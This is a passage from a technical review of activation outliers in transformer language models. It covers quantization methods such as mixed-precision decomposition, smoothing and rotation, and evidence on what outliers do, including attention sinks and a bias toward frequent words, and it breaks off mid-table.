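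The damage from clipping can depend strongly on the limit. In *Outlier Suppression*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a series of limits on a full-precision RoBERTa on QNLI, clipping the outputs of GELU, the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block. Reducing all values between 10 and 100 to 10 left accuracy unchanged at 91.02%, but with lower limits it dropped abruptly, to 85.93%. Only about 3% of the tokens produced values above 10, so accuracy depended on the smaller, more widespread values at this point in the network rather than on the most extreme ones.

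These values lie inside the feed-forward block, so the result does not directly apply to outlier dimensions of the hidden state, which are large for most tokens. But it does show that the largest activations are not always the most important.

Testing whether a model needs the full size of its outlier dimensions would require clipping those coordinates alone, at full precision and at several limits. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues isolate them this way. The zeroing experiments remain more direct evidence that a model depends on these coordinates than any failure of 8-bit rounding.

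## Quantization methods that preserve what outliers contribute

Simple 8-bit quantization fails because the outliers set a rounding step that is too coarse for everything else. Several methods avoid this by rewriting the matrix product $XW$ in an exactly equivalent form that is easier to round. Depending on the method, the large values are handled in a separate multiplication, partly absorbed into the weights, or spread across all coordinates, but none of the methods sets them to zero.

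### Multiplying the outlier dimensions separately

Dettmers and colleagues built their method, LLM.int8(), on mixed-precision decomposition. Let $O$ be the set of hidden coordinates with at least one value above 6 in magnitude. The sum over coordinates then splits into two parts:

$$Y_{tk} \approx \sum_{j\in O} X_{tj}W_{jk} \;+\; s_t\,r_k\sum_{j\notin O} q_{tj}\,p_{jk}.$$

The processor computes the first part, which contains the outliers, in 16 bits. It computes the second part in 8-bit integers, with one step size $s_t$ for each token and one step size $r_k$ for each output column. Because the second part has no outliers, its step sizes fit the ordinary values.

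Suppose a token has activations of 60, 1 and 0.2, and the matching weights are 0.01, 0.5 and −2, which we leave unrounded for simplicity. The exact result is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7. If all three activations share one 8-bit step size, the 0.2 rounds to zero and the result is 1.07. If the 60 is kept in 16 bits and the other two activations in 8, the step size for those two is about 0.008 and the result is 0.71. Dropping the 60 would give 0.11, even though the other two activations are just as accurate.

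The table shows perplexity on web text for the five models from the earlier comparison. All quantized versions use separate scales for each token and each output column.

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Absmax with decomposition | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |
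| Zeropoint with decomposition | 25.69 | 15.92 | 14.43 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Decomposition brings the 13-billion-parameter model back to a perplexity of 12.45 with either zeropoint or absmax quantization. Without decomposition, zeropoint gave 13.47 and absmax gave 16.48. The lopsided range that zeropoint handles better must therefore have come almost entirely from the outliers.

Dettmers and colleagues count at most seven outlier dimensions per model in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so the 16-bit part adds only about 0.1% to memory use. That count uses their full definition, which requires an outlier feature to appear in a minimum share of layers and token positions. The decomposition, however, selects any dimension with a single value above 6, so it also covers a massive activation at one token if the value is still that large after normalization. It may therefore select more than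 seven dimensions for some inputs.

The method nearly halves the memory needed for BLOOM-176B, a large open model, but it can be slower than plain 16-bit arithmetic. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that a batch of 256-token inputs on OPT-13B took 237 milliseconds with the method and 153 milliseconds with 16-bit arithmetic.

Decomposition gives the outliers more precision and the ordinary values a finer quantization step, so the recovery in perplexity could come from either change or both.

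### Dividing the outliers without making them more precise

The method that Lee and colleagues propose, MUXQ, helps separate the two effects. They wanted to avoid 16-bit multiplication because many chips in phones and other small devices handle it inefficiently. They divide each outlier column by four and restore the missing three quarters through a second integer product:

$$X_O W = \tfrac{1}{4}X_O W + 3\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}X_O W.$$

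A value of 60 becomes 15. If the outlier columns still contain the largest values, the step for the whole matrix falls from 0.47 to 0.12, and an ordinary value of 0.2 rounds to 0.24 instead of zero. The outlier itself becomes no more accurate, because its rounding error is a quarter as large while it is stored as 15 but grows fourfold when the two products restore the full contribution.

Lee and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with one scale per matrix and 8-bit weights. They again simulated the rounding and did not measure speed. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2.

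| GPT-2 version | Activation bits | Simple rounding | MUXQ | LLM.int8() | 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8 | 50.6 | 29.6 | 28.5 | 25.2 |
| Medium | 8 | 22.5 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 18.5 |
| Medium | 6 | 801.9 | 38.2 | 25.0 | 18.5 |
| Large | 8 | 17.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.5 |
| Large | 6 | 40.0 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 16.5 |

In the smallest model, MUXQ removes about 77% of the increase in log perplexity and LLM.int8() removes about 83%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finer rounding of the ordinary values. Lee and colleagues attribute the wider gap between the methods at 6 bits to the 16-bit outliers in LLM.int8(). However, LLM.int8() also removes the outliers from the quantization range entirely, while MUXQ only shrinks them by a factor of four, so finer rounding of the ordinary values could also explain the gap.

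### Smoothing

A separate activation scale for each hidden coordinate would solve the problem but is impractical on integer hardware. Xiao and colleagues simulated this method on Meta's open OPT-66B model. Average accuracy on four tests was 69.4% with a scale for each coordinate, 32.9% with a scale for each token, and 69.5% for the 16-bit model. Random guessing would score about 31%.

Smoothing gets much of this benefit by applying the scales before anything is rounded. It divides each activation channel by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same factor:

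$$Y_{tk} = \sum_j \frac{X_{tj}}{s_j}\,\bigl(s_jW_{jk}\bigr), \qquad s_j = \frac{(\max_t |X_{tj}|)^{\alpha}}{(\max_k |W_{jk}|)^{1-\alpha}}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much of the range moves into the weights. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the largest activation and the largest weight of a channel become equal. The factor is about 11 for a channel whose largest activation is 60 and whose largest weight is 0.5:

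| Channel | Largest activation, before | After | Largest weight, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 60 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The ratio between the two activation ranges falls from 60:1 to about 8:1, while the ratio between the two weight ranges rises from 1:1 to about 8:1. With one 8-bit scale per matrix, the ordinary channel's largest activation rises from 2 steps above zero to 16, and its largest weight falls from 127 steps to 16. This loss of weight precision is acceptable because the weights had more precision than the model needed.

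The activations usually come directly from a LayerNorm, so dividing that channel's learned scale and bias by $s_j$ shrinks its activations by the same factor without adding computation when the model runs. Xiao and colleagues estimated the activation ranges in advance from 512 sentences of training text. This works well because an outlier dimension is large for nearly every token and varies little. If a channel's maximum came from a single token, the same division would push the channel's other entries closer to zero and make them harder to round accurately.

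Moving the activations' whole range into the weights ($\alpha = 1$) fails because the weights then have outliers. For OPT-175B, only values of $\alpha$ between about 0.4 and 0.6 worked well. Llama-2 needed 0.85 or 0.9, and GLM-130B, in which about 30% of the activations are outliers, needed 0.75.

The next table compares 8-bit versions of OPT-175B. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage. The mean is taken over seven tests, including LAMBADA.

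| Method | LAMBADA | Mean accuracy | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 74.7% | 66.9% | 10.99 |
| Simple 8-bit | 0.0% | 35.5% | 93,080 |
| Outlier Suppression | 0.0% | 36.0% | 96,151 |
| LLM.int8() | 74.7% | 66.7% | 11.10 |
| Smoothing, one scale per token | 74.7% | 66.5% | 11.11 |
| Smoothing, one fixed scale per matrix | 74.6% | 66.8% | 11.17 |

Smoothing represents every value in these products with 8 bits, including the outliers. The largest outlier has the same relative error as under simple quantization, at most about 0.4%, because it sets the quantization step in both. OPT-175B collapses under simple quantization but works normally with smoothing, so the precision of its outliers cannot explain the difference. This extends the earlier result from BERT to a much larger model.

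Outlier Suppression, the method of Wei and colleagues, came slightly earlier and contains a special case of the same idea. A LayerNorm output with scale $\gamma_j$ and bias $\beta_j$ can be written as

$$\gamma_j z_j + \beta_j = \gamma_j\left(z_j + \frac{\beta_j}{\gamma_j}\right),$$

where $z_j$ is the normalized input. Wei and colleagues quantize only the part in brackets and move $\gamma_j$ into the modules that follow. This amounts to smoothing with $s_j = \gamma_j$, so it can shrink only those outliers that a large scale produces. In BERT-base it would shrink coordinate 308 in the later layers, where the scale reaches 1.67. Coordinate 381 has a scale of 0.185 in layer 11, and dividing by that would make its values more than five times as large. Their method also clips the activations, which cuts off part of the largest values. According to Xiao and colleagues, it works for small models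 such as BERT but, as the table shows, fails for OPT-175B.

Some models need smoothing more than others. Simple 8-bit quantization lowers BLOOM-176B's average accuracy from 68.2% to 64.2%, but GLM-130B's from 73.8% to 26.9%. Smoothing restores both almost completely. With smoothing, quantization raises the perplexity of Llama-2, Falcon, Mistral and Mixtral by at most 1.3%. Xiao and colleagues published no results for simple quantization of these newer models, and they note that Llama's outliers are generally milder, so some of the models might have done nearly as well without smoothing.

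Smoothing is no longer enough at 4 bits. A symmetric 4-bit format has only seven levels on each side of zero, so a largest value of 5.5 requires a step of 0.8. The ordinary channel in the example has a maximum of 0.7, so it can use only one level on each side.

### Rotation

A rotation can spread one large value over the whole hidden state. A matrix $Q$ is orthogonal if $QQ^{\top} = I$, so that

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W).$$

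Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, apply this to an entire network. A rotation does not change the length by which RMSNorm divides a vector, so normalizing a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating the normalized one:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xQ) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\,Q.$$

The learned scales would break this equality because each one multiplies a single coordinate. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore first multiply the scales into the weight matrices that follow. They then rotate the initial token vectors by $Q$, multiply each matrix that takes the hidden state as its input by $Q^{\top}$, and multiply each matrix whose output goes into the hidden state by $Q$. Each block still performs its original computation, but adds a rotated output to a rotated hidden state, and the final output layer undoes the rotation. They make all of these changes once, in the stored weights.

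They use a Hadamard matrix with randomized signs for $Q$, in which every entry is $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. In two dimensions, it turns the vector (60, 1) into about (43.1, 41.7). In 4,096 dimensions, a single entry of 60 adds $60/64$, or about 0.94, to some coordinates and subtracts the same amount from the others.

Suppose the other coordinates have a typical size of 1. Before rotation, 4-bit quantization needs a step of about 8.6, which rounds all of these coordinates to zero. After rotation, every coordinate is ±0.94 plus a mixture of the ordinary values, and this mixture also has a typical size of 1. The largest coordinate is likely to be between 4 and 5, which allows a step of about 0.65.

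Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, measured the effect of rotation on outliers using kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. In LLaMA-2-7B, the kurtosis of the activations exceeds 200 in many layers, and a random rotation lowers it to about 3 in all of them. They also trained the rotation on 800 text samples to minimize the quantized model's loss, keeping the original weights fixed.

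The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for Llama-2 models with 4-bit weights, 4-bit activations and a 4-bit cache (the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens). QUIK, a mixed-precision method, keeps 256 features in higher precision.

| Method | Features in higher precision | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | – | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant | 0 | 83.12 | 35.88 | – |
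| QUIK | 256 | 8.87 | 7.78 | 6.91 |
| QuaRot | 0 | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |
| SpinQuant | 0 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

(The SmoothQuant results here come from *QuaRot*. Liu and colleagues report a perplexity of about 700 for the 7B model, so the size of the failure depends on the implementation, but the model is useless either way.)

The rotated models still lose some accuracy at 4 bits. With QuaRot, the 7B model's average accuracy on six tests falls from 69.8% to 65.6%, and the 70B model's falls from 77.1% to 76.0%. At 8 bits, the loss nearly disappears even with simple rounding. Perplexity is then 5.50 for the 7B model and 3.33 for the 70B model.

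Some outliers occur inside the blocks, where rotating the hidden state does not remove them. The feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, so rotating the function's input does not simply rotate its output. Both methods therefore apply another Hadamard rotation after this function while the model is running and undo it in the next weight matrix. When Liu and colleagues used only the rotations they could merge into the weights, the 7B model had a perplexity of 9.2. Adding the rotations inside the blocks lowered it to 5.9.

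Liu and colleagues also tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2-7B with 4-bit weights and activations. The best scored 13 percentage points higher than the worst in average accuracy, and scores varied by 6 points even among random Hadamard rotations. All these versions compute exactly the same function before rounding, so a quantized model's accuracy can change greatly while the underlying function and its dependence on outliers stay the same.

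Training the rotation reduces this variation. Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 16.2 points over random Hadamard rotations, but the advantage is probably smaller. The 16.2-point gain is for Mistral-7B. The two scores listed there for the random version, 52.7% and 52.4%, are identical to those of another configuration in the same table and may be a copying error. For the other two models in that table, training the full set of rotations adds about 1.6 to 2.2 points.

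### Rotation and massive activations

Hadamard rotations usually work better than other random rotations at 4 bits. Xiang and Zhang (2024), in *DFRot*, traced the difference to the few tokens with massive activations. For ordinary tokens, both kinds of rotation reduce the rounding error by about the same amount. For tokens with massive activations, a Hadamard rotation reduces it only slightly and a general random rotation makes it much larger. Xiang and Zhang then kept only these tokens in 16 bits, often fewer than one in a thousand, and measured perplexity again:

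| Model | Random rotation | With those tokens in 16 bits | Hadamard rotation | With those tokens in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.68 | 6.30 | 6.37 | 6.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.96 | 6.17 | 6.27 | 6.17 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 6.00 | 5.38 | 5.51 | 5.40 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10.54 | 7.83 | 8.20 | 7.82 |

The difference between the Hadamard and random rotations almost disappears. A simplified example suggests why the two differ in the first place. After normalization, a token with one massive activation is close to a vector with a single entry of 64 and zeros elsewhere. 4-bit rounding stores this vector accurately without rotation. A Hadamard rotation turns it into 4,096 entries of 1 or −1, which are also easy to store. A general random rotation produces entries of many different sizes, up to nearly 4, and rounding them to 4 bits introduces a typical error of about 0.15.

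When the weights undo the rotation, that error spreads over all the original coordinates. In the earlier example of a token with a massive activation, the ordinary coordinates are about 0.013 after normalization, so the error is more than ten times as large. The damage may therefore come from error in the ordinary coordinates rather than in the massive activation. Attention can then carry the error to the rest of the text.

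Keeping the affected tokens in 16 bits is mixed-precision decomposition by token instead of by coordinate, and it complicates the computation. Xiang and Zhang instead adjust the rotation, giving extra weight to the rounding error on these tokens. Tuning the rotation this way on a single text sample lowered the perplexity of 4-bit LLaMA3-70B by nearly one point.

### A direction in the hidden state

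The rotated network computes the same function as the original, although it has no outlier dimension in its hidden state. What the model depends on is therefore the size of the hidden state along a certain direction. In the original network that direction happens to coincide with one coordinate axis. If $e_j$ is the unit vector for outlier coordinate $j$, then

$$(hQ)\cdot(e_jQ) = h\cdot e_j = h_j .$$

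The large value is still present after rotation, along the direction $e_jQ$.

Zeroing coordinate $j$ in the original model corresponds to subtracting the component along $e_jQ$ in the rotated model. This subtraction changes all coordinates a little, and it does exactly as much damage as the original ablation because the two networks are equivalent. Zeroing any single coordinate of the rotated model removes only a small part of that component. An analyst who looked only for unusually large coordinates in a rotated model would find none and could wrongly conclude that the model no longer depended on outliers.

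This argument concerns a network that has already been trained. It does not show why training puts the large values on a coordinate axis, or whether a model trained without them would be as good.

### More bits for a few columns

Newer hardware, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, supports 4-bit microscaling formats, which divide each vector into blocks of 32 values that share a scale. An outlier therefore increases the rounding error of at most 31 other values instead of the entire vector. Rotation works less well with these formats because it spreads an outlier from one block into all of them. *MXSens* (Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that rotation also makes the values within a block asymmetric, which increases the rounding error.

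Harma and colleagues return to mixed precision instead. They score each column $j$ of the input to a layer by the sum of its squared activations,

$$H_{jj} = \sum_t X_{tj}^2 ,$$

and give the 32 highest-scoring columns 8 bits. The remaining columns get 4 or 6 bits, depending on their scores and on how strongly rounding in that layer affects the model's output.

Storing the top 32 columns of every layer in Llama-2-7B with 6 bits and the rest with 4 left perplexity about 0.5 above that of the full-precision model. Raising those 32 columns to 8 bits reduced the excess to about 0.3. Giving 8 bits to more columns, up to 160 per layer, brought no significant further improvement, so precision matters most in a small set of columns.

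Harma and colleagues conclude that the columns with extreme outliers need 8 bits. But the 32 selected columns share a scale, so the largest outlier in the block determines how coarsely the others are rounded. If that outlier is 60, the rounding step is about 2 with 6 bits and 0.5 with 8 bits. A column in the same block with values around 3 therefore benefits far more from the extra bits than the outlier does. Storing the outlier in 6 bits and its neighbours in 8 would show whether the outlier or its neighbours need the extra precision.

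On Llama-3-8B with a 4-bit cache, MXSens reaches a perplexity of 7.99, compared with 8.76 for QuaRot and 6.13 for the 16-bit model. (The paper's abstract gives 7.63 for this setting, but its tables show that figure for a 16-bit cache.) On Qwen1.5-7B, QuaRot does better, with 9.55 compared with 9.95 for MXSens. MXSens also uses slightly more storage, about 4.27 bits per value including the shared scales. Neither approach is clearly better for all models, and the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

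### Keeping the outliers' contribution

Decomposition, smoothing and rotation all keep the outliers' contribution to the matrix product. The evidence that outliers are important comes from the zeroing experiments and not from the success of these methods, which would work equally well whether or not the model needed that contribution.

The repairs do narrow down what the models need. The contribution can pass through 8-bit numbers, and it does not have to sit in one coordinate. They leave open whether its variation between tokens matters, because they preserve that as well. One more exact rewriting could help to test this. With $m$ for the vector of average activations and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones,

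$$XW = (X - \mathbf{1}m^{\top})W + \mathbf{1}m^{\top}W .$$

The last term is the same for every token, so the model could store it as a bias. If an outlier coordinate takes the values 55, 60 and 65 at three tokens, subtracting 60 leaves only −5, 0 and 5 to quantize. Setting these remainders to zero would be mean replacement on a dimension that is large for most tokens. If perplexity then stayed the same, the coordinate would be working as a constant, as massive activations do in LLaMA2.

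## What outliers do inside a trained model

What a constant does in a network depends on which computation it enters. At a single token it can attract attention, and in the last layer it can favour certain words. Some researchers argue that outliers are more than constants and reflect a word's frequency, its position or the subject of a text. These proposals concern different kinds of outlier, and the evidence for each comes from only a few models:

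| Proposed function | Kind of outlier | Models with the most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant term in attention | massive activations | LLaMA2, LLaMA3 |
| Fixed preference for frequent words in the output | dimensions that are large in the last layer | Pythia-12B and four other language models |
| Tracking the frequency of the input word | outlier dimensions | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Tracking position | outlier dimensions | BERT, RoBERTa |
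| Holding class labels after fine-tuning | dimensions with high variance | GPT-2, ALBERT |
| Marking the subject of a text | dimensions with a large average value | Gemma-2-2B |

### A constant term in attention

Sun and colleagues found that from layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B onwards, just after massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that have them. The attention scores between ordinary tokens are often negative in these layers, while the tokens with massive activations get slightly positive scores. Softmax turns a moderate gap in scores into a large gap in attention. If one token has a score of 1 and a hundred others have a score of −5, the first token receives about 80% of the attention.

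To see what these tokens contribute, they split the output of attention into two parts. For a token $t$, let $p_{ti}$ be the attention it gives to token $i$, let $v_i$ be the value vector that token $i$ supplies, and let $C$ be the set of tokens with massive activations. Then

$$o_t = \sum_{i\in C} p_{ti}\,v_i \;+\; \sum_{i\notin C} p_{ti}\,v_i .$$

For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", $C$ contains the first word and the first full stop. The first sum was nearly identical at every token $t$ and similar for other inputs. Attention therefore adds almost the same vector everywhere, as an explicit bias would. This fits the earlier result that replacing massive activations with their averages leaves LLaMA2's performance intact.

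The split also shows a second effect. Suppose the tokens in $C$ share one value vector $v_C$ and receive a total attention of $a_t$. With $r_t$ for the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, the output is

$$o_t = a_t\,v_C + (1-a_t)\,r_t .$$

If $a_t$ rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the first term grows by less than 6%, but the total contribution of all other tokens halves. The amount a head takes from the rest of the text can therefore change greatly while the first term stays nearly constant. Some researchers think this rescaling is the main purpose of outliers, and they have tested the idea by training modified models.

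In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether attention sinks depend on massive activations. In the first layer of LLaMA3-8B, they removed the feed-forward block's contribution to the start-of-sequence token and let the rest of the model run normally. This token's vector is normally at least a hundred times as long as the others, but after the removal it stayed within twice their length. The share of attention heads giving the token an average weight of at least 0.3 fell from 85–100% to zero.

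The removal also prevented what they call a compression valley, a sharp fall in the entropy of the hidden states in the middle layers. To compute this entropy, they stack the hidden states of all tokens into a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ and take

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

$H$ is low when most of the matrix lies along one direction. It fell to 0.02 in the intact model but stayed at 0.4–0.5 after the removal. (The paper describes these values both as normalized and as measured in bits, so their absolute scale is unclear.)

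Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a massive activation forces this entropy down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value is the maximum of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all vectors $v$ of length one, and choosing $v$ along the first token's vector already gives at least $M$. Therefore

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}.$$

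If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, $p_1$ is at least 99.9%, so the entropy must be close to zero.

This bound does not measure how varied the other tokens are. The matrix includes the first token, and without that row the collapse would not be guaranteed. The entropy therefore returns after the removal mostly because of arithmetic. The disappearance of the sinks is more informative because it depends on what the attention heads have learned.

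The results differ between models. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up massive activations in several stages, so removing one stage only partly reverses the fall in entropy. In some models, attention sinks remained even after the entropy recovered. Gemma-7B starts with very long vectors at all tokens, apparently from its initial embeddings, then shortens all but the first. In OpenAI's GPT OSS models, each attention head has a learned extra score that can absorb attention without supplying a value vector, yet the first token still becomes a sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that these models still need the first token to add a constant to the output. If so, giving heads somewhere to put unused attention does not replace everything a sink does.

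They conclude that massive activations cause attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that this cannot be true of transformers in general. When they trained a model with an element-wise function in place of normalization, its largest activation was 153, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, but its share of sinks was higher (61% compared with 46%). The two findings are compatible if the causal claim is limited to the trained model. The heads of LLaMA3-8B recognize the first token by its large values, while a model trained without such values learns to recognize it another way.

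### How feed-forward blocks produce the constant

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks write the large values, and one or more late blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between change the affected coordinates by a hundredth to a thousandth of their size. The table shows six of the models, with the paper's block numbers converted to layers.

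| Model | Layers | Feed-forward blocks that write the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | layer 2 | feed-forward, layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | layer 4 | feed-forward, layer 39; attention, layer 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | layers 4 and 5 | feed-forward, layer 27; attention, layer 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | layer 5 | feed-forward, layers 45–47; attention, layer 48 |
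| Qwen3 8B | 36 | layer 7 | feed-forward, layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | layer 7 | attention, layer 40 |

The two Llama entries match the layers where Sun and colleagues first saw massive activations in their 2024 study. Attention blocks contribute to the cancellation in four of the six models, and the only block listed for Qwen3 14B is an attention block.

The large values come from a multiplication inside the feed-forward block. For a token with normalized hidden state $x$, the block computes two projections for each intermediate entry $m$, a gate $g_m\cdot x$ and a second value $u_m\cdot x$. It passes the gate through the function SiLU, multiplies the two and applies the down-projection weights $W_{jm}$:

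$$Y_j = \sum_m W_{jm}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_m\cdot x)\,(u_m\cdot x).$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged (5 becomes 4.97) and turns large negative ones into almost zero (−5 becomes −0.03). For tokens that develop massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it changes the gate values very little. Without SiLU, the output is a quadratic form:

$$Y_j \approx \sum_m W_{jm}\,(g_m\cdot x)(u_m\cdot x) = x^{\top}S_j\,x, \qquad S_j = \tfrac12\sum_m W_{jm}\left(g_m u_m^{\top} + u_m g_m^{\top}\right).$$

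In the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ of the matrix $S_j$ is far larger than the rest. Nearly all the output then depends on how far the input points along the matching direction $s$, a vector of length one. Since RMSNorm gives $x$ a squared length of $d$, the number of coordinates,

$$Y_j \approx \lambda_j\,(s\cdot x)^2 = \lambda_j\,d\,\cos^2\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. Squaring makes the block highly selective. A token with a cosine of 0.05 gets only 1% of the output of a token with a cosine of 0.5.

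This also describes what a super weight does. In the affected coordinates, the down-projection has unusually large weights $W_{jm}$ for a few entries $m$, and the vectors $g_m$ and $u_m$ point in nearly the same direction. The product of their dot products with the input is then almost a square, and the large weight multiplies it.

The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. If a common factor $(s\cdot x)^2$ drives both massive activations, their standard deviations should be equal as percentages of their averages. The measurements from the 2024 study agree with this. The percentages are 5.5% for both activations in LLaMA2-7B, and 1.1% and 1.0% in LLaMA2-13B.

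Almost any token triggers the mechanism if it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item of seven models at the first position, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions are rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its hidden state towards $s$. Full stops and line breaks attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, so they undergo much the same transformation.

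Since normalization makes these tokens nearly identical, their key vectors can vary in only one or two dimensions. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to these keys than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, and those heads form attention sinks. In other heads, the queries are about equally far from both sets of keys, and attention depends on the content of the text.

Large activations can also form without a gated feed-forward block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with purely linear feed-forward blocks and models with attention blocks alone, and these still reached maximum activations of 688 and 637, respectively. These values built up over many layers, whereas the quadratic mechanism explains why massive activations appear so suddenly in Llama and Qwen models.

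### A fixed preference for frequent words in the output

Late layers usually cancel massive activations before a model makes its prediction. Many models still have outlier dimensions in the last layer, where they directly affect the output. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, zeroed these dimensions in eight models and measured how often each model correctly predicted the next token in 50,000 WikiText fragments. They also did the reverse, keeping only the outlier dimensions and zeroing the rest of the layer.

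| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Outliers set to zero | Only outliers kept | Different tokens predicted, intact | Different tokens predicted, outliers set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
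| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

(The paper's text gives 36 as the largest number of outlier dimensions, but its table lists 38 for Qwen-14B.)

In the first five models, zeroing the outliers lowers accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points and leads the model to predict a wider range of tokens. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changes accuracy by more than 0.1%. When only the outliers are kept, the models mostly predict very common tokens. Pythia-12B, for example, predicts "the" in 15,272 of the 50,000 cases.

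The output layer explains how this works. It gives each vocabulary item $w$ a score, or logit, by multiplying the last hidden state $h$ with a vector of weights $U_w$. With $O$ for the set of outlier dimensions,

$$z_w = \sum_{j\in O}U_{wj}h_j \;+\; \sum_{j\notin O}U_{wj}h_j .$$

If the outlier dimensions hardly change from one text to another, the first sum is a fixed bonus or penalty for each word. Llama's output layer has no bias, and a constant coordinate is one way to provide one. In many outlier dimensions, the output weights also correlate with word frequency much more strongly than in ordinary dimensions.

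In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions favour frequent words even when the context calls for something else, and the rest of the layer has to outweigh this default. Macocco and colleagues found that in contexts where the model predicts "States", the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as in contexts where it does predict "the". A bonus of 5 multiplies a word's odds by about 150 relative to a word that gets no bonus. The model still predicts "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions add even more to that word's logit. The same pattern held for other words that the outliers do not favour.

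In Pythia-12B, the preference for common words develops before the outlier dimensions do. After 500 training steps, the model predicted only 667 different tokens and predicted words such as "the" and "of" too often. It had just one outlier dimension at that point, and removing it made no difference. Many outlier dimensions appeared at around 3,000 to 4,000 steps. Removing them reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points at step 4,000 and by 5.4 at step 64,000. Training seems to have moved an existing preference into a few dimensions.

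The other three models do not fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the relevant logits nearly cancel out, and removing these dimensions has little effect. Stable-12B depends on its outliers, but it predicts fewer different tokens without them, so they must do something else. Macocco and colleagues do not establish what that is.

Their ablation uses only zeros. Replacing the same dimensions with their averages would test directly whether the model needs them to be constant.

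### Word frequency in BERT and RoBERTa

Puccetti and colleagues also connected outliers with word frequency, but with the frequency of the input word. They ran BERT-base on WikiText and compared the size of each outlier coordinate with the frequency of the current token in BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random coordinates, though it varied with depth. For coordinate 381, it was highest in layers 4–6, where removing the coordinate also does the most harm. For coordinate 308, it was high in the early layers and weak in the late ones, but removing that coordinate harms word prediction most near the end of the network. Frequency could therefore explain the importance of 381 better than that of 308. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 behaves like 381 and coordinate 77 like 308.

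BERT's outlier dimensions are also connected with attention. In many heads, most tokens attend to the same few targets, often punctuation or the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the end of a sentence. When Puccetti and colleagues removed the two outliers, this pattern disappeared from layer 10 on an example from MNLI. Across 1,500 passages, tokens with larger outlier values also tended to receive more attention. Frequent words, special tokens and attention sinks overlap so much in BERT that a correlation with one may be due to another.

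To test whether frequency has a causal effect, they trained three small BERT models from the same initial weights on differently prepared text. The table shows each model's MNLI accuracy before and after removing its most damaging outlier.

| Training text | Intact | Outlier removed | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 378 |
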